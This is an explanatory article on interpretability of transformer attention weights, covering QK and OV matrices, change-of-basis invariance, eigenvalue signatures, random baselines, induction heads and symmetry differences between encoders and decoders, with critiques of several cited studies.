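# Structural patterns in transformer attention weights and what they explain about model behaviour

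## Attention heads and the matrices that define them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each token, a probability for every token that might come next. Most of its computation handles each token position separately. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and four matrices of learned numbers define each head. Researchers find that certain properties of these matrices recur across heads, repeated training runs and families of trained models. Some of these regularities are learned, but others follow from the shape of the matrices or from chance and would also appear in an untrained model. Even a learned regularity may not explain much about the model's behaviour.

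### Two meanings of "attention weights"

The term "attention weights" can refer to a head's learned parameters, which are fixed after training, or to the numbers the head computes for each text, which specify how much each token attends to each earlier one. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, uses the term both ways within a few pages. Here, "weights" means the learned parameters, and "attention map" means the numbers computed on a given text. An attention map depends on the text as well as the weights, so the same head can produce a sharply focused map on one sentence and a diffuse one on the next.

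### One head, step by step

Interpretability researchers have analyzed GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, more often than any other model. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists its dimensions: vectors of 768 numbers, 12 layers, 12 heads in each layer and texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Each head has a width of 64, which is the vector width divided by the number of heads in a layer.

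The model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, at every token position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. We write xᵢ for the vector at position i. An attention head has a query matrix Q, a key matrix K and a value matrix V, each with 64 rows and 768 columns, and an output matrix O with 768 rows and 64 columns.

1. At position i the head computes a query, qᵢ = Qxᵢ, which has 64 numbers.
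2. At every position j up to and including i it computes a key, kⱼ = Kxⱼ, also 64 numbers.
3. The score of position i on position j is the dot product of query and key divided by the square root of the head width: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / 8.
4. The softmax function exponentiates the scores of position i and divides each by their total. Scores of 2 and 0 become shares of about 0.88 and 0.12. These shares, Aᵢⱼ, form one row of the attention map.
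5. Each position j also has a value, vⱼ = Vxⱼ. The head averages the values, using the shares Aᵢⱼ as proportions, into a result rᵢ of 64 numbers.
6. The output matrix turns the result back into 768 numbers, Orᵢ, and the model adds them to the residual stream at position i.

Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) shows that this is equivalent to running each head separately and summing the outputs, so it makes sense to study one head by itself.

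The six steps leave out two details of real models. Before a head reads the residual stream, layer normalisation centres and rescales the vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that almost all of this is a fixed linear operation that an analyst can merge into Q, K and V, leaving only a scaling factor that differs at each position. GPT-2 also adds learned constants (biases) to its queries, keys and values. Morrow (2026) proves in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that some of these biases have no effect. For example, a constant added to every key shifts all the scores of position i by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift.

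### The QK and OV matrices

Substituting the first two steps into the third gives

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ / 8

where ᵀ marks the transpose, the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Queries and keys have disappeared from the formula. Only their combined matrix QᵀK matters for the score. In the same way, whatever position j contributes to the output at position i equals Aᵢⱼ (OV) xⱼ. Elhage and colleagues named these products the QK matrix and the OV matrix. The QK matrix scores how strongly one position attends to another, and the OV matrix fixes what the head writes once it attends there.

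In GPT-2 small, both products are 768 by 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64 because each head's queries, keys and values have only 64 dimensions. At least 704 of the 768 independent directions in the residual stream therefore have no effect on a given head's keys, and the same is true for its queries and its values.

The products are worth comparing because the raw matrices have no fixed meaning. The simplest illustration comes from *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026): multiply a head's query matrix by a positive number c, divide its key matrix by c, and every score stays as it was. The general case works with any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M. Replace K by MK and Q by (M⁻¹)ᵀQ, and the new product is

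((M⁻¹)ᵀQ)ᵀ (MK) = Qᵀ M⁻¹ M K = QᵀK.

Changing the coordinates shared by Q and K can alter every entry of both matrices without changing the model's behaviour. The same is true of V and O. A large entry in Q, or a row that stands out, may therefore reflect only the coordinates that training happened to produce.

M has 4,096 entries, and Q and K together have 98,304, so 1/24 of the query and key parameters are redundant. Morrow derives the general fraction, which is 1/(2H) for a layer whose H heads divide the width equally. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier theorem on attention without positional encoding: outside degenerate cases, two attention layers that compute the same function can differ only in the order of their heads and in these internal changes of basis. An analyst who keeps the two products and discards the four factors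 therefore loses nothing about a head's function.

Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream could similarly be rotated, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. This makes the individual entries of a QK matrix hard to compare between separately trained models, so researchers rely on summaries that a rotation does not change.

### Eigenvalues, singular values and the Frobenius norm

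An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix maps onto itself, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. When a head attends to a vector along an eigenvector of its OV matrix, it writes a multiple of that vector, in the same direction if the eigenvalue is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which correspond to a rotation.

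Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors a matrix into ordered pairs of directions, one for input and one for output, each with a nonnegative strength called a singular value. In a QK matrix, each pair has a query direction and a key direction, and the singular value measures how much the score rises when the two occur together. The Frobenius norm measures a matrix's overall size and equals the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is also the square root of the sum of its squared singular values.

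The singular values of a symmetric matrix, one that equals its transpose, are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. In other matrices, the two can be completely different. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) has only zero eigenvalues, but it passes on the second coordinate at full strength and has a singular value of 1. Elhage and colleagues made an error related to this difference. Multiplying two matrices in either order gives the same nonzero eigenvalues, and their software used this fact to save time. It also applied the shortcut to the Frobenius norm, which depends on singular values and can change with the order. As a result, one published diagram of how heads read each other's output was wrong, and the corrected version showed more connections.

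A QK matrix is rarely symmetric, but like any square matrix it can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a symmetric matrix and an antisymmetric matrix (one that equals minus its transpose). As O'Desky explains, swapping which vector is the query and which is the key leaves the symmetric part's contribution to the score unchanged and reverses the sign of the antisymmetric part's contribution.

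### How position enters the score

The formula so far does not depend on word order, except that a token cannot attend to later ones. Models add information about order through a positional scheme, and three such schemes matter for comparing weights.

GPT-2 learns one vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer. The attention score in the first layer is therefore a sum of four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. All four use the same QK matrix. The original transformer adds its fixed sine and cosine vectors at the same point.

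*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary encoding, or RoPE, which adds nothing to the residual stream. It groups the 64 numbers of a query or key into 32 pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. Position affects the dot product of a query and a key only through the difference between their rotations, which depends only on the distance between the tokens.

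Attention with linear biases (ALiBi), introduced in *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021), is simpler still. It subtracts from each attention score a penalty proportional to the distance between the query and key positions. The slope of the penalty is fixed throughout training but differs between heads, ranging from 1/2 to 1/256 in a layer of eight heads.

| Scheme | Score, leaving out the division by 8 | Changes of basis that leave the scores alone |
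|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors | (xᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (xⱼ + pⱼ), in the first layer | any invertible M |
| RoPE | xᵢᵀ Qᵀ R K xⱼ, with a rotation R set by the distance i − j | one rotation and one scaling per plane |
| ALiBi | xᵢᵀ QᵀK xⱼ minus a fixed multiple of i − j | any invertible M |

The last column matters to anyone who interprets weights. In a RoPE model, the rotation R stands between Q and K, so M and its inverse cancel only if M commutes with every such rotation. Tran and colleagues prove that M can then only rotate and rescale within each of the 32 planes, which leaves 64 free numbers, compared with 4,096 in GPT-2. An analyst can therefore compare how strongly a RoPE head uses its fast-turning and slow-turning planes, which isn't possible in GPT-2 because the coordinates of a query are arbitrary. RoPE doesn't restrict the change of basis for the value and output matrices. However,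 a RoPE head has a different QK matrix for every distance between tokens, and the plain product QᵀK describes only a token's score on itself. Many newer models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Morrow notes that this ties the heads' changes of basis together.

### Previous-token heads, induction heads and the IOI task

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues repeated sequences. After "A B … A", it attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) measured both in GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once, so that ordinary grammar could not help. A head's previous-token score is its average attention from each token to the one before it. Its induction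 score is its average attention from a repeated token to the token that followed the first occurrence. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 (numbered layer.head, from zero) had the highest previous-token scores. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest induction scores.

The two types work together. In small attention-only transformers, Elhage and colleagues found that a previous-token head in the first layer copies each token's identity one position forward. An induction head in the second layer builds its keys from this copied information, so the query from a later A matches the position after the earlier one, which holds B. This is an example of composition, in which a later head uses its query, key or value matrix to read what an earlier head wrote.

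The main part of Wang and colleagues' study concerns a whole behaviour, indirect object identification (IOI), and they computed their random-token scores to check heads they had already identified there. The task is to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went out; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time, and the correct name's average probability was 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model. Its prompts may differ, or it may use a stricter criterion than ranking the correct name above the repeated one.

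Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, with help from the induction heads. Others, which they call S-inhibition heads, pass this information to the queries of the name-mover heads, which attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. A circuit is a set of connected components, like this one, that carries out an identifiable task.

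### Weights, circuits and features

Weight-level analysis examines a model's parameters without running the model. It measures the spectra, norms or degrees of symmetry of matrices, or multiplies matrices to show what one component could pass to another. O'Desky's survey of 9,512 heads in fourteen models needed no text. An analyst can also multiply a head's matrices by the model's token embeddings to get a table of every token against every other, though for a vocabulary of about 50,000 the table has about 2.5 billion entries. The weights establish what a head can do. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, computes how far RoPE's rotations can alter a head's scores and calls the result a capacity, because a head that can respond to position may not do so on a particular input.

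Circuit-level analysis takes a model, a task and a set of prompts, and identifies the causal roles of components in that task. To study indirect object identification (IOI), Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell. They also used path patching, a finer technique that changes only what one head passes directly to another. Such experiments show what a component does, but only on the prompts tested. The IOI circuit they found also failed the hardest of their own completeness tests.

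Feature-level analysis identifies learned directions, called features, in a model's internal activations on a large body of text, and measures how they interact. Researchers use it because single coordinates of the residual stream, or of a query or key, mean little, and because a model can store more features than it has dimensions (superposition). They usually train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and then try to describe the text each direction responds to. Multiplying the model's matrices along the path between two features gives a virtual weight, the direct effect of one on the other. The analysis therefore requires running the model to collect activations for the dictionary, as well as access to its matrices to compute virtual weights.

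## What makes a pattern structural and reproducible

Someone who measures a QK matrix and gets a striking number still has to find out whether training produced it. Five tests help:

1. The quantity does not depend on the coordinates a head happens to use for its queries and keys.
2. It differs from the value that random matrices would give.
3. The architecture does not force it on every head.
4. It recurs across heads, training runs and model families.
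5. It predicts or causes something in the model's behaviour.

A quantity that passes the first four tests is a real pattern in the weights, but even a learned pattern may explain nothing about what the model does. It is useful for interpretation only if it is also linked to behaviour.

In the heading above, "structural" describes a regularity in the matrices themselves. O'Desky uses the word more narrowly, for properties that follow from how a head is built, as opposed to learned ones.

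### Why each test is needed

A head's queries and keys can change coordinates together without affecting the scores. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any measurement altered by such a change describes one way of writing the model down rather than the model itself. The angle between two keys is one such measurement. For example, if a head without rotary encoding has the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), their cosine is 0.71. Multiplying the second coordinate of every key by 10 and dividing the second coordinate of every query by 10 leaves every score the same, but the keys become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their cosine falls to 0.10.

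KeyDiff saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys, which it chooses by their cosines, so it can discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues object to explaining KeyDiff's success by the geometry of the keys, though they don't dispute that it works. The angles between keys remain arbitrary even under RoPE, because RoPE still allows a different scaling in each plane.

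Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights and that the geometry of those weights is a fact, but it is a fact about one training run. A broader claim requires showing the same geometry with other seeds, the random numbers that set a model's initial weights and the order of its training texts.

Random matrices also have regularities, so a measurement needs a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes an ordinary significance test. The analyst runs the same method on B copies of the model with randomised weights and counts the copies, b, that score at least as well as the trained model. The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B), so the smallest possible value with 99 random copies is 0.01. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that high scores for how well sparse-autoencoder features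 fit a verbal description do not prove that the network has learned anything. One possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, which even a random network passes on.

A random baseline also identifies most properties that the architecture forces, provided the random matrices are constructed the same way as the trained ones. If the baseline used random 768 × 768 matrices of full rank instead, a QK matrix's rank of 64 would wrongly appear to be a result of training. A proof is better where one exists, because it shows that the property holds in every head and so can't explain a difference between two heads.

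Forced properties recur in every model, so recurrence alone isn't evidence of learning. The heads of one model also aren't independent observations, because they share its data, seed and residual stream. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, reports that this dependence inflates the variance of head-level statistics by factors of 3.6 to 6.9, and therefore treats whole models as the unit when comparing positional schemes. The comparison then has little statistical power, because with three RoPE models and four others, even a perfect separation gives a p-value of 1/35, or about 0.029.

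Evidence that a weight pattern predicts behaviour is not necessarily evidence that it causes that behaviour. In GPT-2 small, Li found a rank correlation of 0.47 between a head's previous-token score and the antisymmetric share of its QK matrix. Li then deleted the antisymmetric part from one head at a time. Neither this share nor any other spectral measure Li tried predicted which heads depended on that part, with all correlations about 0.1 or smaller.

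Bento's measure of positional capacity does well on some of the tests but leaves others unresolved. The measure is the squared Frobenius norm of the change that RoPE's rotations make to the QK matrix at a given distance, divided by the squared norm of the unrotated matrix and averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. Permitted changes of query and key coordinates don't alter it. Adding a constant to all the scores of one query can alter it without changing the attention map, though Bento expects ordinary training to keep such constants small. In four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the measure's rank correlation with the induction score lies between −0.55 and −0.74, and each model's ten strongest induction heads fall within the lowest 7 to 30 percent of values. So the pattern recurs across these models and predicts a behaviour, but a low value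 isn't enough to make a head an induction head.

Bento doesn't compare these values with a random baseline, which would be easy to add because the expected value for random Q and K depends almost entirely on the rotation angles. The evidence of practical use is also thin. YaRN, a method for extending a model to longer texts, modifies the rotary encoding and worsens predictions on short texts. On 512-token texts, applying it to every head of Mistral 7B raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.6 to 19.4. When Bento applied it only to the half of the heads with the highest capacity, perplexity rose less, to 12.9. Bento didn't test a random half, so the smaller increase may come simply from changing fewer heads.

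### A head small enough to work by hand

Let the residual stream have two dimensions and the head a width of one, with query vector Q = (1, 0) and key vector K = (0.6, 0.8). The QK matrix then has rank one, and it splits into its symmetric and antisymmetric parts like this:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| QK matrix | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| Symmetric part | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0 |
| Antisymmetric part | 0, 0.4 | −0.4, 0 |

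The eigenvalues of the symmetric part are 0.8 and −0.2, because they must add up to 0.6, the sum of its diagonal, and multiply to −0.16, its determinant. The eigenvector for 0.8 points along the sum of the query and key vectors, (1.6, 0.8), and the eigenvector for −0.2 points along their difference, (0.4, −0.8). A token's score on itself is positive if its vector lies along the sum, because its query and key then have the same sign, and negative if its vector lies along the difference, because they then have opposite signs.

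In O'Desky's general formula, the eigenvalues are (1 + t)/2 and −(1 − t)/2, where t is the dot product of the query and key vectors, each of length one. One is positive and the other negative unless the two vectors lie on the same line.

The whole matrix has a Frobenius norm of 1. The norm of its antisymmetric part is the square root of 0.4² + 0.4², so the antisymmetric share of the norm is about 0.57. In general the share is √((1 − t²)/2). It is zero when the query and key vectors coincide, and it rises to 1/√2, or 0.707, when they are orthogonal. (Matrices of higher rank can exceed this, up to a share of 1 for a purely antisymmetric matrix.)

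### The baseline of 0.707

Large random matrices have the same share. The symmetric part of a matrix consists of the average of each entry and its mirror image across the diagonal, and the antisymmetric part consists of half their difference. If the two entries are unrelated, each part has on average half of the squared norm, or about 0.707 of the norm. For products of random Gaussian query and key matrices, O'Desky calculates that the antisymmetric part's expected share of the squared norm is exactly (N − 1)/(2N), where N is the width of the residual stream. This share does not depend on the width of the head, and for GPT-2 small it is 0.4993.

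Li gets 0.707 with a stricter baseline, which keeps each trained head's singular values and randomises only the directions. Since only the directions differ, a head that departs from this baseline must have query and key directions that are related in some way. In GPT-2 small, 140 of the 144 heads depart from it by more than two standard deviations, compared with about seven expected by chance.

A head with no structure has a share of 0.707, so that value alone doesn't show a balance between attention that treats a pair of tokens alike in both directions and attention that doesn't. It doesn't show that a head is random either, because the two-dimensional head above would also score 0.707 if its query and key vectors were orthogonal, even if training had learned both of them precisely.

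### Migliarini's self-suppressing head

Head 1.5 of GPT-2 small attends from a token to other tokens of the same category, for example from "cat" to "dog" or from "red" to "blue". It hardly attends to the same word, even when that word occurs several times. Migliarini looked for the cause in the QK matrix, and O'Desky re-examines that analysis.

A token's score on itself depends only on the symmetric part, S, because the antisymmetric part contributes zero whenever the query and key come from the same vector. Leaving out the division by 8, the self-score of a vector x is

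xᵀSx = λ₁(p₁·x)² + λ₂(p₂·x)² + …

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of S and the p's are its eigenvectors. The squares can't be negative, so only a negative eigenvalue can lower the sum. Migliarini counted 33 negative eigenvalues among 64 and took them as the cause of the self-suppression.

The argument seems sound, and the formula is correct. But the count means little without knowing how many negative eigenvalues other heads have.

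### O'Desky's signature theorem

Let n be the head width and N the residual stream width. O'Desky proved in September 2026 that if the n rows of Q and the n rows of K are all linearly independent of each other, the symmetric part of the QK matrix has exactly n positive eigenvalues, n negative ones and N − 2n zeros. These three counts are the signature of the matrix.

The condition requires the head width to be at most half the width of the residual stream, which holds in any layer that divides its width among two or more heads. Within that limit, almost every choice of Q and K satisfies the condition, so random matrices satisfy it with probability 1. The theorem also covers RoPE and ALiBi. Every head in O'Desky's survey of trained models had the predicted counts.

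The proof has two steps.

- The QK matrix has rank at most n, so it sends a space of at least N − n dimensions to zero. On that space xᵀSx is zero as well. On the space spanned by the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, xᵀSx is positive for every vector except zero. The two spaces can therefore share only the zero vector, and their dimensions can add up to at most N. This leaves room for at most n positive eigenvalues, and the same argument limits the negative ones to n.
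- Twice the symmetric part sends x to Qᵀ(Kx) + Kᵀ(Qx), a combination of the rows of Q and K. Because the rows are independent, the result is zero only if both Qx and Kx are zero. The vectors that satisfy this form a space of N − 2n dimensions, so S has exactly 2n nonzero eigenvalues. With at most n of each sign, there must be n of each.

The theorem requires the independence condition as well as low rank. Without it, a head could use the same matrix for queries and keys. QᵀK would then be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so no token could have a negative score on itself. The small head worked out above, with one positive and one negative eigenvalue, is the case n = 1 and N = 2 of the theorem.

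For GPT-2 small, the theorem gives 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues in every head that meets the condition. Migliarini listed only the 64 eigenvalues of largest magnitude. The theorem doesn't determine how many of those are negative, but 33, one more than half, is about what a random head would show.

### What survives of the original claim

The theorem fixes the number of negative eigenvalues but not their sizes or directions. O'Desky's survey shows that the sizes differ from head to head. Negative eigenvalues are necessary for a negative self-score, but other heads have them too, so their presence can't explain why this head avoids repeated words.

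The directions can. For any two vectors x and y, the symmetric part satisfies

xᵀSy = ½(xᵀSx + yᵀSy) − ½(x − y)ᵀS(x − y).

The score between "cat" and "dog" therefore exceeds the average of their two self-scores exactly when (x − y)ᵀS(x − y), the self-score of the difference between their vectors, is negative. A more specific version of Migliarini's explanation is that the head has strong positive eigenvalues along directions that words in one category share, and strong negative eigenvalues along directions that distinguish those words from each other. The architecture does not guarantee this arrangement, and comparing this head with the other 143 could test the explanation.

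Migliarini also multiplied the negative eigenvalues by factors such as 0 and −0.5 and recomputed the scores. Tokens then scored higher on themselves, and the categories stayed visible. The rise in self-scores is weak evidence because it follows from the algebra. With the negative eigenvalues set to zero, the last term of the identity can never favour a different word in any head. The categories' survival is more informative, since deleting half the eigenvalues could have destroyed them.

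### Weights that look Gaussian

The entries of trained weight matrices have a regularity that is easy to find but hard to use. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) plots histograms of the entries in GPT-2's weight matrices and finds nearly Gaussian distributions throughout, without the extreme outliers found in the model's activations. Only the layer normalisation parameters clearly depart from this pattern.

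Conjecture suggests that the bell curve may not come from training, because the weights could have started out Gaussian and moved little. It also suggests that training could produce the curve by adding up many weakly related updates, since such sums tend towards a Gaussian whatever the starting point. Conjecture proposes training a model from non-Gaussian initial weights to see whether the bell curve still appears.

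The histogram also misses any structure that depends on how the entries are arranged. Shuffling all the entries of a matrix would leave its histogram unchanged but destroy whatever the matrix computes. Singular values depend on the arrangement, and Conjecture finds that in GPT-2 medium they follow a power law with a sharp drop at the end, unlike those of a random Gaussian matrix. Conjecture says that such basic statistics don't explain a network's behaviour, though they can narrow down the theories worth considering.

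*Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post still marked as work in progress, extends the comparison to fourteen models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Mistral families. The entries of Q and K are close to Gaussian in all four families, but their product, the QK matrix, has heavier tails. Multiplying random Q and K matrices gives almost exactly Gaussian entries, because each entry is a sum of many small terms (64 in GPT-2), and the post's simulations confirm this. The heavier tails therefore pass the baseline test.

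They are less robust to a change of coordinates. A change of basis inside the head can reshape the histograms of Q and K, and a rotation of the residual stream can reshape the histogram of their product. The scale of the entries also varies between models. The spread of the entries of Q and K is five to ten times smaller in Mistral 7B than in Llama 3.1 8B, although the two models have the same width and the same number of heads and layers. The post suggests that this may be because the models scale their attention scores differently, but doesn't confirm it.

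Each entry of the QK matrix links two coordinates of the residual stream, not two tokens, and a large negative entry raises the attention score whenever those coordinates have opposite signs. A heavier negative than positive tail, which some GPT-2 heads have, therefore doesn't show that the model has learned more strong signals against attending than in favour of it, although *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads* interprets it that way.

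## What theory predicts about trained query-key matrices

A random baseline can show that training has changed a QK matrix, but not why. Working out what each training step adds to the matrix is one way to look for the reason. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) does this for encoders such as BERT, which learn to fill in hidden tokens and can attend in both directions, and for decoders such as GPT-2, which learn to predict the next token and can attend only backwards. The derivation predicts symmetric QK matrices in encoders and QK matrices with a few unusually large columns in decoders. A separate theory predicts that weight decay, the routine shrinking of all weights during training, lowers the rank of QK and OV matrices.

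### The gradient as a sum of outer products

Write W for the QK matrix QᵀK and leave out the division by 8. In the score xᵢᵀWxⱼ, the entry of W in row a and column b is multiplied by coordinate a of xᵢ and coordinate b of xⱼ. The derivative of the score with respect to W is therefore the outer product xᵢxⱼᵀ, a rank-one matrix containing every product of a coordinate of xᵢ and a coordinate of xⱼ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) is

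G = Σ βᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼᵀ

where the sum covers every pair in which position i can attend to position j, and βᵢⱼ is the rate at which the loss rises with that score.

Saponati and colleagues leave out the softmax, layer normalisation and biases. The outer-product form still holds when these are included, because the softmax changes only the coefficients βᵢⱼ, and with layer normalisation xᵢ stands for the normalised vector.

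A less harmless approximation is that training changes Q and K, not W itself. A gradient step of small size η changes their product by approximately

−η(QᵀQG + GKᵀK).

Saponati and colleagues treat this as proportional to G, which would be exact if QᵀQ and KᵀK were the same multiple of the identity matrix. That can't be true in a single head of GPT-2 small, where both matrices have rank at most 64. The paper works with whole layers instead, so its W is the sum of the QK matrices of all the heads in a layer, which no individual head uses to compute its scores.

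### Why filling in hidden tokens favours symmetry

If positions i and j can attend to each other, the pair contributes two terms to the gradient:

βᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼᵀ + βⱼᵢ xⱼxᵢᵀ.

The outer products xᵢxⱼᵀ and xⱼxᵢᵀ are transposes of each other, so their weighted sum is symmetric when the coefficients are equal. For example, let xᵢ = (1, 0) and xⱼ = (0, 1), with coefficients 1 and 0.8. The off-diagonal entries of the sum are 1 and 0.8. Those of its symmetric part are both 0.9, and those of its antisymmetric part are only 0.1 and −0.1.

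In a decoder, the later token can attend to the earlier one, but the earlier token can't attend to the later one, so one of the two terms is missing. With the same vectors, the remaining term splits into symmetric and antisymmetric parts of equal size. The argument therefore predicts that decoders favour neither symmetry nor antisymmetry.

The result for encoders depends on the assumption that βᵢⱼ and βⱼᵢ have the same sign and similar size. Saponati and colleagues justify this by saying that predicting token i from token j resembles predicting j from i. But once the softmax is restored, βᵢⱼ contains the attention share Aᵢⱼ as a factor, so the two coefficients can differ greatly when only one token attends to the other.

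Encoders also predict only the hidden tokens, usually 15 to 30 percent of the text. In the derivation, only pairs of hidden tokens contribute both terms, and they make up the same share of all terms. That share is right for the last layer, but more pairs contribute in earlier layers, where visible tokens also affect the predictions through their own queries because later layers use their outputs.

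### The argument for large columns

Column b of W determines how coordinate b of the attended token affects the score, and row a does the same for coordinate a of the attending token. Saponati and colleagues argue in three steps that training produces large columns.

1. They compare what a single context token adds to the columns and to the rows. They assume that the vectors of the predicted tokens are independent, with mean zero and unequal variances across coordinates, and that the context token's vector is independent of them with equal variances. The expected squared norm added to a column then exceeds that added to any row whose coordinate has below-average variance. When the token is being predicted, the roles of rows and columns are exchanged.
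2. They count the two roles. In a text of N tokens, the token at position k is context for N − k later tokens and is itself predicted from k − 1 earlier ones. They assume that most tokens tend to come early enough to be context more often than they are predicted. With hidden-token prediction, the two counts are equal on average.
3. They conclude that large columns become more common than large rows, using a lemma that a distribution with greater variance is more likely to exceed a high threshold than one with the same mean and smaller variance.

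This argument is flawed. The squared norms of a matrix's columns and those of its rows add up to the same total, so the columns can't have larger norms overall. Only the spread of the norms can differ. Under the assumptions of step 1, the rows rather than the columns have unequal expected norms, so the outliers should be rows. The published proof derives a greater variance for the row norms but then draws the opposite conclusion.

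The lemma is also false in general. A variable that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has variance 1 and never exceeds 5. A variable that is 10 or −10 with probability 0.001 each, and otherwise zero, has a variance of only 0.2 but exceeds 5 with probability 0.001.

Step 2 has another weakness, which Saponati and colleagues partly acknowledge. If tokens are independent and equally likely at every position, the two counts are equal in decoders too. Training texts cut at arbitrary points should give nearly equal counts. The derivation also treats xᵢ as the token being predicted, but a decoder's query comes from the token before it. If trained decoders do have dominant columns, the reason is still unknown.

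### What the trained models show

Saponati and colleagues measure both properties with scores that are zero on average for random matrices. The symmetry score is the squared norm of the symmetric part minus that of the antisymmetric part, divided by the squared norm of W. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and −1 for an antisymmetric one. (The printed formula has an extra factor of 2, which contradicts the stated range. If the published values include it, all of them should be halved.)

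The directionality score is a row total minus a column total, divided by their sum, so negative values indicate dominant columns. The row total is the sum of all row norms that exceed the mean row norm by a chosen number of standard deviations, and the column total is calculated the same way from column norms. Unlike the symmetry score, the directionality score can change when the residual stream is rotated, so it partly reflects the coordinates the model ended up with after training.

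The table gives medians across layers.

| Model | Training task | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | hidden tokens | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT-base | hidden tokens | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | hidden tokens | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ModernBERT-base | hidden tokens | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| BEiT-large | hidden image patches | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| GPT-2 | next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | next token | 0.12 | −0.26 |
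| Mistral 7B | next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Encoders are generally more symmetric than decoders. Saponati and colleagues plot the same ordering for other vision models and for audio models, but do not list the values. The exception is ModernBERT, an encoder that scores slightly below the decoder DistilGPT2 (0.19), even though it hides 30 percent of its tokens in training, twice as many as BERT, and hiding more tokens should add paired terms.

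Decoders that use grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys, score between 0.00 and 0.03 (Llama 3, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B). Decoders whose heads have their own key matrices, including GPT-2, GPT-J and the smaller Llama 2 models, score between 0.07 and 0.19. The near-zero scores may come from sharing keys, or from how the layer-wide matrix is assembled when keys are shared, rather than from next-token prediction.

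The evidence on directionality is weaker. BERT-tiny has the most dominant columns of any model compared, despite being an encoder. Llama 3 8B appears twice in the published table, at −0.65 and 0.01. In encoder-decoder models such as T5, the encoder is more symmetric than the decoder, but the two don't differ significantly in directionality.

Published models differ in many ways besides their training objective, so Saponati and colleagues ran a more informative test by training the same 12-layer architecture on both hidden-token and next-token prediction. The scores for symmetry and column dominance both started at zero. Hidden-token training produced more symmetry, and next-token training produced more dominant columns, on all three datasets: Wikipedia, the web collection Red Pajama, and the Jigsaw set of online comments. In the encoders, late layers became more symmetric than early ones.

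O'Desky measured individual heads rather than layer sums and found that decoders also tend towards symmetry. In each of the fourteen decoders surveyed, between 76 and 99 percent of heads have a larger symmetric part than the random baseline. O'Desky lists this as unexplained. Tokens attending to themselves may contribute, since the terms βᵢᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ are symmetric under either objective.

### Starting an encoder with symmetric matrices

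If encoders become symmetric during training, making them symmetric from the start might save training time. Saponati and colleagues tested this by initializing each query matrix randomly and setting the key matrix equal to it. They measured the speed-up as the share of training epochs saved in reaching the ordinary model's final loss.

| Encoder and dataset | Final loss, ordinary start | Final loss, symmetric start | Speed-up |
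|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, Jigsaw | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 layers, Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 layers, Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 layers, Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 layers, Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 layers, Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

The benefit is smaller in the deeper model, and on Jigsaw it disappears. The published results give one loss per condition, so random variation between runs could explain the smallest differences, but it is unlikely to explain those for the 4-layer models on Wikipedia and Red Pajama. The matrices initialized as symmetric lost some symmetry during training but stayed more symmetric than those initialized the ordinary way.

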